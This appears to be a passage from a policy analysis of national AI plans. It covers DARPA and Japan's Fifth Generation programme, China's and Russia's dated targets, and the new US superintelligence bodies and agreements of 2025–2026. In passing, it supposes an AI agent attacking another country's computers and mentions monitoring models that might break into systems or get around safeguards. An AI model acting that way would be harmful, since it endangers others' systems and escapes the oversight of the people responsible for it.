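| Self-driving scout vehicle | Cancelled, though research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's assistant | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Naval battle management | Two working expert systems for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition and language processing | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
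| General-purpose expert system | Not achieved |
| Much faster parallel computers | Achieved, but hard to program for most tasks |

Towards the end of Strategic Computing, DARPA stopped describing its goal as machine intelligence and pursued fast computing for its own sake. The program closed in June 1993 with little public notice.

### Wrong date, wrong path

A plan can miss its deadline because it has the wrong date or the wrong technical path. If only the date is wrong, the method would work given more time, so the remedy is patience. But more time on the wrong path would not produce the result and would only waste more money.

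Self-driving vehicles are the best example of a goal with the wrong date. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes the vehicles of the 1980s as slow and easily confused by small changes in the road, largely because computers couldn't process images fast enough. The same line of research led to DARPA's desert races for driverless cars in the 2000s, and then to the driverless taxis now on American streets. This progress took a change of method as well as more time, because today's driverless cars learn from data much of what the 1983 plan expected people to write down as rules.

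The general-purpose expert system was the wrong approach. DARPA aimed for systems of 30,000 rules running at 12,000 rules per second, on the theory that slow computers had held the technology back. Fast computers arrived, but the expert systems still didn't scale. One difficulty was the labour of writing the rules. MYCIN, a well-known system of the 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA had hoped to speed up the writing, but nobody found a way to organise so many rules so that they worked together sensibly.

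Logic programming at ICOT is harder to classify because it worked as a way to write software for parallel machines, and Bibel thought it would eventually catch on, but it failed as the route to an economy run on reasoning machines. More inferences per second did not help. The speed target was precise and easy to check, but it measured how quickly the machine could reason, not whether it had enough knowledge to reason about.

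The third problem, after the date and the path, was that specialised machines take years to design, and mass-produced chips improve in the meantime. The speed of ICOT's own single-processor machines quadrupled every three years. At that rate, ordinary computers would become about ten times faster in five years, enough to cancel a tenfold advantage from special design. Bibel conceded that this was happening, although he expected specialised machines to win eventually. ICOT's large programs ran only on its own hardware, so the ministry paid for two more years of work to move them onto standard machines. DARPA made a similar mistake by buying special AI computers for its researchers just as the field was switching to ordinary workstations, a market shift that Brooks had correctly predicted.

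Bad management is another possible explanation, at least for DARPA. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made matters worse. The review *ARPA and SCI* argues that better managers could not have made expert systems work. Japan's experience supports this argument. ICOT kept the same long-range goals throughout and had an admired scientific director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, but its technology still found few users.

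DARPA's turnover may even have helped it change course. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, had little patience with the original plan and moved to end the main expert-system contracts within four years of the programme's start. ICOT reviewed its plans at every stage but never reconsidered its central bet. Bibel considers this steadiness a virtue, arguing that nobody could fairly test the approach until the machines and basic software existed, but that argument would justify continuing almost any long project, however badly it was going.

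### The defence of the programmes

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the usual verdict that the Japanese project failed. They argue that its purpose was basic research to benefit the whole world and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. The ministry invited foreign researchers and gave the software away, which fits their account. But Gallaire, who knew the project well, expected some practical use after ten years, and the companies that lent ICOT their engineers presumably did too.

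The stronger defence is that the programmes trained people. ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200 (Michard 1992), and many more passed through because companies rotated their staff. Bibel wrote that hundreds of young Japanese researchers learned the state of the art and made contacts abroad. Gallaire agreed that they had gained real skills and predicted that Japanese industry would draw on them when it needed designers of parallel computers, though this was still untested in 1992.

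The evaluations also have a built-in bias. The ministry invited foreign scientists who, according to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and it held the event partly to thank them. Bibel says his judgement may be biased. The favourable verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than the admissions that the project had little practical use, which the evaluators had no reason to exaggerate. None of the evaluators could show what the same researchers would have achieved with the money elsewhere.

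The evidence for lasting infrastructure is better in the United States. DARPA funded MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers email in a chip design and receive a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled up to 1,880 projects a year and helped with early work on graphics chips and new processor designs. MOSIS began before Strategic Computing, so that program accounts for only part of these results.

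Military planners also gained DART, a program for scheduling transport, and used it in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time claimed that within months DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He had an interest in saying so, but Roland and Shiman also list DART among the programme's remarkable successes.

America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with MCC, chip and computer makers, Microsoft and the film industry, which advanced computer graphics. They believe Japan had chosen the wrong path before the Americans responded.

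### Using the case to judge later plans

The episode gives good reason to distrust claims about a rival's progress from people who want a larger budget. Cooper privately thought the Japanese threat was weak but still used it to argue for funding. The episode also suggests that a plan needs a point at which its sponsors can abandon the main method as well as adjust the details. Spending on skills and shared facilities held its value better than spending on a particular machine. This fits Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on training engineers, though he has in mind a much broader workforce than a few hundred specialists.

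AI plans with target dates do not always fail. Speech recognition met its goals, and China's later national plan, which also sets dates, rests on different technology. AI had few paying customers in 1983, while today's systems have hundreds of millions of users. Planners therefore have much more evidence that the basic method works, though they could still be wrong about how much it will achieve.

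The case also provides very little evidence about the harm of being late. Reasoning machines of the kind Feigenbaum expected did not arrive in Japan or anywhere else by 1993, so no country had the chance to dominate the others with them. If Japan had succeeded, the same American spending might now seem barely enough, or too little.

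## China's and Russia's national plans with target dates

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an AI plan with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Six weeks later Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2019 he approved a Russian strategy that also runs to 2030. China says it has already passed the output target it set for 2030. Russia has struggled to get the chips, money and people it needs.

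### The plan of 2017

China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It said developed countries were already competing over talent, standards and core technology, and that China had to build its own first-mover advantage. It also acknowledged that Chinese researchers had produced few major original results, that the country lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading specialists. It claimed a world lead only in speech and image recognition.

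| Deadline | China's intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over ¥150 billion | Over ¥1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over ¥400 billion | Over ¥5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over ¥1 trillion | Over ¥10 trillion |

China's targets for its core AI industry imply growth of 20% to 22% a year between 2020 and 2030. The planners therefore expected steady expansion, without a sudden jump from a breakthrough in any one year. None of the goals for the three stages mentions AGI.

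The State Council allowed for surprises. It ordered annual and mid-term reviews, and told officials to adjust their programmes to "new trends in technological development". It also wanted to fund basic research that might change the direction of the field, including research that scientists disagreed about. Japan's Fifth Generation planners had also reviewed their work at every stage, but they had committed to logic programming from the start. The Chinese planners instead supported at least eight areas of theory, from machine learning to brain-inspired and quantum computing.

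### Who carries out the plan

An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the plan, under a committee of senior leaders. But the State Council wanted companies to choose the technical routes and take the lead on product standards. The government was to provide guidance, fund research, build shared facilities and write rules.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the translators of the plan warned readers not to take every part of it equally seriously. Rogier Creemers compared it to a Santa's list and thought officials had included some passages only to placate other parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought a science ministry that was losing influence had shaped the plan, linking AI to almost every programme it ran. They also doubted that officials would lead the work, because private companies held the data and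 could pay for the best people. Creemers still expected the government to put considerable resources into the plan.

Companies and local governments can see from a national target like this what Beijing will reward. Within months the science ministry had picked companies to run what MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* calls "national AI open innovation platforms", meant to share tools with smaller firms. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. Provinces and cities published their own AI plans, and in 2018 Tianjin announced a ¥100 billion fund. Local leaders have a personal reason to do this, since their promotion can depend on how well they deliver national priorities.

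The system can move money quickly, but it also encourages duplication and relabelling. The easiest way for a city to get more AI companies is to call its existing software companies AI companies. Large funds did not guarantee results either. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80% of the industry, so Tianjin is not among the leaders despite its large fund.

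### Did China meet its targets?

China met the 2020 target, but estimates of the margin differ. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, put the AI industry at ¥303.1 billion that year, twice the target (Xinhua Silk Road, 2021). The market research company iResearch (2021) put the core industry at just over ¥150 billion, barely above the target. CAICT's figure is for "the AI industry", without the word "core", so a wider definition may explain some of the gap.

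CAICT estimates that China's AI industry was worth more than ¥1.2 trillion in 2025, up 40% from the year before. *Chinese AI firms top 6,000 in 2025* (Evelyn, 2026) quotes a vice-minister who gave the same figure for the core industry. That is three times the 2025 target and also above the 2030 target. If a stricter count again halved CAICT's figure, the industry would have been worth ¥600 billion, well above the 2025 target but below the one for 2030.

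Nobody can say which count is right, because China has had no official definition. CAICT recently led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies, nine years after China set the target.

CAICT's breakdown for 2025 gives a better idea of what the total contains.

| Part of the industry | Share | Approximate size | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
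| Applications | 55% | ¥660 billion | 22% |
| Foundational infrastructure | 38% | ¥456 billion | 59% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | ¥84 billion | 189% |

The sizes come from applying the shares to ¥1.2 trillion. Models, which most people have in mind when they talk about an AI race, make up a small share. The growth rates imply that about half of the year's increase came from infrastructure. A rush to build computing centres can therefore push the industry past its target before many factories or hospitals have changed how they work.

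The official figures also go out of date. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who said the core industry had passed ¥1.2 trillion. The vice-minister had given the same figure for 2025 almost a year earlier, so it doesn't show how much the industry grew in 2026.

The other targets are harder to check. The State Council never explained how to tell whether China had become the world's primary AI innovation centre. It also wanted an initial set of AI laws by 2025. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, finds no sign that a comprehensive AI law is imminent.

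### What the planners missed

China's State Council completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017, the month after Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's large language models. The plan listed natural language processing as one of eight key technologies, alongside virtual reality and drones, but did not suggest that a system trained to predict text might eventually write software or do research.

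The industry ministry was more specific that December, in an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) reproduces. By 2020, it wanted facial recognition to detect more than 97% of faces in busy scenes, speech recognition to be 96% accurate and translation between Chinese and English to be more than 85% accurate. It also wanted Chinese chips that could run "mainstream" neural networks, such as convolutional networks, which are mainly used on images, and recurrent networks and their variant long short-term memory, which read a sentence one word at a time. Transformers soon replaced the last two for most language work.

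It would be unfair to blame the ministry for missing a paper that was six months old, since American officials didn't foresee large language models either. The mistake seems to have done little harm. Chips designed for neural networks are useful for more than one kind of network, and engineers trained on recurrent networks can learn to build transformers. The output targets did not depend on any method, which made them poor guides to technical progress but meant the plan could survive a change of technology that would have ruined a plan like ICOT's.

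Chinese companies were still unprepared when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Regulators responded with interim rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. DeepSeek, which released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, did more than any other company to change foreign opinions of Chinese AI. It had grown out of a hedge fund and was not among the companies the science ministry had chosen to run its platforms. This fits Triolo and Webster's view in 2017 that China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030 but that "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". The plan may still have helped DeepSeek indirectly, for example by expanding AI courses at the universities where it recruits.

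### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

On 26 August 2025 the State Council released its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which set targets for how widely people use AI. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six fields in which AI is to spread: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

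These percentages may be easier to reach than they look. It's unclear from the sentence that sets them whether they refer to people, households, companies or new products. Officials count AI-powered smartphones and computers as smart devices, and manufacturers shipped more than 100 million such devices in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. Since people replace their phones every few years anyway, China could come close to 90% through ordinary shopping, with little change in how anyone works.

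Ministries have turned the initiative into narrower goals. In manufacturing, they plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. More than 30% of major manufacturers now use AI, by the industry ministry's count. But that count presumably treats a factory that uses a camera to spot faulty parts the same as one that has reorganised its whole production line, and the history of electricity suggests that reorganisation brings most of the gains. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, lists high deployment costs and fragmented uses as obstacles to large-scale adoption.

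The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, carries on from AI Plus and covers 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since large language models became popular and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Its drafters wanted China to become self-reliant in chips, computing infrastructure and basic software, then use AI to raise productivity across the economy. They also briefly called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development".

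At a press conference during the congress, the head of China's economic planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than ¥10 trillion by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure for related industries in 2017. The figures probably match because the category is loose enough to fit the number, though the planners may have forecast very well.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

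Analysts reading the same documents disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI or mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals. American officials who believe it is racing may decide that slowing down is too risky, while those who think it mainly wants practical uses may worry less about losing a few months.

The disagreement is partly about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which does several kinds of task. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI has been part of the state's ambitions from the start and quotes the 2017 plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence". DigiChina's translators rendered what appears to be the same phrase as "data-driven common AI". The phrase is one item in a long list of research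 topics, under the heading of big data, so it is weak evidence of the state's ambitions in either translation.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls China's new five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant objects that the same Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017. Another replies that a five-year plan matters more because it sets the country's main priorities, which usually affect officials' promotions.

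Chinese companies provide stronger evidence for the racing view than any official phrase does. DeepSeek has said since its founding that it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond it to superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing does not need to choose between developing the most advanced models and deploying AI widely, because it is combining both in a single state-directed effort. A government could also keep its most ambitious project secret, which would make published plans a poor guide.

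China has published a great deal of AI policy, most of it about deployment. AI Plus sets target dates and percentages for the spread of devices and agents. The five-year plan sets no date for AGI, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* interprets the plan's phrase "exploring pathways" as deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. The plan also includes parallel development of general-purpose and industry-specific models. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology, an approach largely in line with Jeffrey Ding's theory.

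Public evidence suggests that China's main priority for now is diffusion. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have reason to concentrate its best chips and researchers in one or two laboratories, and nobody has shown that Beijing is doing so. But it is hard to tell whether China prefers to focus on applications or does so partly because American restrictions leave it short of chips for the largest training runs. If the shortage is a reason, its priorities could change once Chinese factories can make enough chips. Much of the spending would be the same in either case, because the same data centre can serve hospitals or train a larger model.

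China's current policy makes some sense when the date of AGI is unknown. Wider use of AI should be beneficial whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2050 or never, and a small research effort keeps open the option of pursuing AGI. The policy would look much worse if AGI came early and gave the first country to build it a lasting lead, because China might then have AI in 90% of its devices and still be behind in AGI.

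### Putin's remark and Russia's strategy

Putin spoke in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year, in a lesson broadcast to schools across Russia. He called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought enormous opportunities as well as threats that were hard to predict. Right after saying that whoever led in AI would rule the world, he said it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its knowledge with other countries, as it does with nuclear technology.

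Most headlines left out the warning and the promise. In full, Putin's remark sounds less like a plan for domination and more like Russia's concern that someone else might monopolize AI. He announced no budget or deadline that day.

Russia adopted its national AI strategy by presidential decree in October 2019, after Sberbank, the country's largest bank and majority-owned by the state, had prepared a draft. The strategy had two target dates, 2024 and 2030, and few numbers. It discussed AGI more directly than China's plan did. It described a universal AI that could think and solve varied problems as a person does, called this a difficult scientific problem and asked for long-term research on it.

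In November 2023 Putin complained that Western AI models ignored Russian culture and said a foreign monopoly in AI would be unacceptable. In February 2024 he approved a revised strategy, which added large generative models, acknowledged a shortage of computing power and set goals for 2030. Russian organisations were to increase their spending on using AI from 123 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 850 billion, or roughly $10 billion. Universities were to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000. Supercomputing capacity available for AI was to grow from 0.073 exaflops to at least 1 exaflop, which is a billion billion calculations per second.

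A Chinese vice-minister put the country's computing power for AI at 1,590 exaflops in 2025. Russia's goal for 2030 is a tiny fraction of that figure, even allowing for differences in how the two governments count. They may be counting calculations of different precision, which can change such totals more than tenfold.

### Ambition without the means

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made nearly every part of the strategy harder to carry out. The United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia stopped selling to Russia. Taiwan's TSMC stopped making the Russian-designed Elbrus and Baikal processors. At the start of 2026, Russia had no factory that could make anything close to a modern AI chip. Smugglers and traders in third countries still bring some in, but this is an expensive and unreliable way to supply a data centre. German Gref, who runs Sberbank,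 said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, were the hardest hardware to replace.

Russia's digital development minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. A target for new graduates does little good if experienced engineers emigrate faster than universities can replace them. Spending on the war also uses public money that could otherwise go to AI. The British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index, behind India and Brazil.

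Russian companies have their own language models. Sberbank develops GigaChat, and in November 2025 it published an early version of a model with about 700 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Yandex, the country's main search company, said in February 2025 that it had built its best model of the time by starting from Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. This saved a great deal of computing and gave Yandex a useful model much sooner than training one from scratch would have.

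Russia can benefit from AI in war without having the world's best model. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find targets by itself using a small onboard Nvidia computer. Narrow uses like this need far fewer chips than training a large language model. Ding and Dafoe found the same pattern in Russia before the First World War, when the navy kept up in submarines but the army could not make good use of electricity.

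Russia's leaders identified the importance of AI in the same summer as China's, and their plan has the same final year, so a better forecast would not have helped them much. China had large internet companies, plenty of engineers and customers, and much more money, and it could adjust when the technology changed. Russia also revised its strategy to include language models, but it still lacked the chips to train them.

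But the comparison can't show how much China's planning contributed. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's, and its internet companies were already strong in 2017. Russia also started a war that cut it off from most of the world's chipmakers. China might have done nearly as well without its 2017 plan.

In practice, Russia has chosen to rely on China's lead. In January 2025 Putin published an order for the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. As long as Chinese companies keep releasing strong models for free, Russian companies can stay close to the frontier at modest cost. Putin has said that nobody should monopolise AI, but Russia would depend on a single country for it if Beijing or the Chinese companies decided that their best models were too valuable or too dangerous to release.

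## The United States: new bodies to prepare for superintelligence

Unlike China and Russia, the United States has no national AI plan with target dates, although its leaders often describe AI as a race. Since December 2025 it has created several bodies to work out how to prepare for more powerful systems. Congress created one by law, in the Pentagon, and President Donald Trump created the others by executive action. Trump also signed a voluntary agreement with six technology companies.

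### From declaring a race to studying it

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order making it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, and the AI Action Plan appeared that July. It described a race for global dominance but didn't estimate when the race would be decided. It proposed to win by removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and persuading allies to adopt American technology.

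Trump was still using this language in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, his December 2025 order against state AI laws. He called the contest a race "for supremacy" but also said the technological revolution was in its earliest days. If so, there may still be time for slow preparations such as training engineers.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, argued that the government should prepare for AGI without guessing whether it would arrive in a few years, a few decades or never, because the consequences would be so large. Mitre, a RAND vice president who had helped to set up the Pentagon's AI office, said the government had at least to avoid technological surprise, which meant knowing what current models could do and what might come next. He also warned against concentrating on a single danger,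 because a crash programme to build AGI first might push China into racing, while a moratorium might let China get ahead.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress took up a similar idea within months. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon by 1 April 2026. Congress put a version of it into section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act and renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act kept the deadline but became law only on 18 December, which left the Pentagon fifteen weeks to set up the committee instead of the eight months Rounds had allowed.

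Under the law, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces in full, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries responsible for weapons buying, research, intelligence and budgets, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. These officials can act on what they learn because they control most of the money, but they have very little time, so more junior staff will probably do the analysis.

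Congress asked the committee to study where AI is heading over several time periods and which technologies could lead to AGI. The technologies it named include frontier models, AI agents, computing modelled on the brain, cognitive science and new chip designs.

The committee must also assess how rival countries might use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and propose defences. Published documents don't settle whether Beijing is racing to AGI, so a judgement based on secret intelligence could be valuable. The remaining tasks concern the Pentagon's own use of AI: writing a policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist, finding ways for commanders to override them, and estimating how much money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

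The law has two gaps that could make the results less useful. It does not define AGI, and forecasts depend heavily on the definition. It also does not ask for dates or probabilities, so the committee could comply by describing trends in general terms. Forecasts of particular abilities, such as running a cyberattack without human help, would be more useful.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee by the 1 April 2026 deadline, or whether the committee has met. Four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The law requires a meeting at least every three months, so a committee formed on time should have met at least twice by December. Even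 that pace is slow for the subject, because at the fastest growth rate in METR's data, time horizons double between quarterly meetings.

The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027. In June 2026, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed making preparation for AGI a duty of the Pentagon's AI office, which has no closing date.

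### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. Trump argued that current systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the older term. The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve AI's image and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

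The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films could qualify. A federal report on "Super Intelligence" may therefore not cover what researchers call superintelligence at all, and officials no longer have a convenient word for the kind of AI they most need to anticipate.

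Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Kratsios had to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI and which other laws would need to change. It isn't clear whether he met the deadline, and Trump did not require him to publish the proposal. On 28 November, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term "mandatory", according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The SEC could try to do this through guidance on company reports. A binding rule would probably need formal rule-making and could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект»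 обязательным к использованию*.

The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. Its *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that only Congress can change the legal definition, but that a new definition could change which products existing AI laws cover. A definition tied to abilities that officials can test could give planners the clear threshold that section 1535 lacks, but one written mainly to promote the industry would not help them.

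### The White House Accord

Trump signed a second document that day, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, during training and use, for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and makes sure the models don't break into computer systems unexpectedly. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor checks it again. Both report to a committee of independent directors, who must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

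These are largely no-regret measures, because a company needs to know what its models can do in any case. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a government official. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it. Arnold & Porter still sees some indirect legal risk, because regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and the SEC could act if a listed company misled its investors. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

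Trump had taken a similar approach in June, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month may be enough to find out that a model can attack a power company's software, but the company may well need longer to fix the software.

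### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members. The former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders.

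Clayton told CNBC that the Force first met on 15 October, when it set up protocols, committees and a study of AI's risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). It has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or on 12 February if it began with the first meeting.

According to press accounts of its charter, the Force will examine biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. Its report must also discuss civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The reported tasks don't include forecasting when more powerful systems will arrive, so the Pentagon's committee is the only one of these bodies known to have that duty.

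The Force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. This may be the most important item in the charter, because such a law would let the government learn about dangerous behaviour even when a company preferred to keep quiet.

The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own Super Intelligence Task Force. It coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI and advises on new laws, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, and is the department's point of contact with Clayton's group.

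| Measure | Powers | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Writes Pentagon policy and strategy, and reports to Congress | None in section 1535 | None of its own, but it can draw on Pentagon offices |
| Super Intelligence order | Changes the wording agencies use | Agencies' existing funds | None |
| White House Accord | None in law | No public funding announced | Company teams and outside auditors |
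| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and advises Trump | None announced | None announced |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinates enforcement of existing law | None announced | Representatives of the FBI and other parts of the department |

None of these arrangements gives officials a new power to inspect a model or stop its release. A small budget is less of a problem for a group that only has to write a report, since it can borrow staff from other agencies. It would be a much bigger problem if the government wanted to test frontier models continuously, which takes specialists and a great deal of compute.

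### Talks with China

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September 2026. On 25 September, Washington announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Beijing's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

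An incident channel between two governments is close to a no-regret measure, because it is useful regardless of when AGI arrives and costs almost nothing to keep open. If an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other, the first country's government can use the channel to explain that nobody ordered the attack. But it can only do this if it knows what happened, and the U.S. government depends on a company to tell it.

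The talks probably won't lead to joint limits on AI soon. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Six days earlier, Kratsios had told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might hold back innovation.

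### The case for speed

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, argued that adversaries would continue if the United States slowed down. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, compared a slowdown to unilateral disarmament. He spoke on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Some developers were pausing parts of their work at the time.

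Stanley also made a case based on diffusion. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he says that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, up from perhaps 80,000 people in the department who used AI before it existed. Jeffrey Ding would presumably approve of this wider use, but the figure doesn't show how much of the Pentagon's work has changed.

Kupor and Stanley are right that a pause by one country would not stop the others. If the first-mover account is correct, losing the lead could do lasting damage. But Trump has also said that the United States has "a very big lead", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. If so, the country could spend a few extra months on safety and still be ahead. The argument for speed is strongest if the lead is small, and the size of the lead depends partly on American controls on chip exports.

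The argument also barely applies to measures that would hardly slow anyone down. For example, a company can report a security breach to the government and continue training. And it doesn't rule out a slowdown that both countries agree to and can verify, the kind Senator Bernie Sanders wants Trump and Xi to negotiate. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but the fear of acting alone isn't a reason to avoid discussing it.

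### Dependence on the companies

Critics in Congress doubt that the new bodies can check what the industry tells them. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the Force would produce real protections or serve as public relations.

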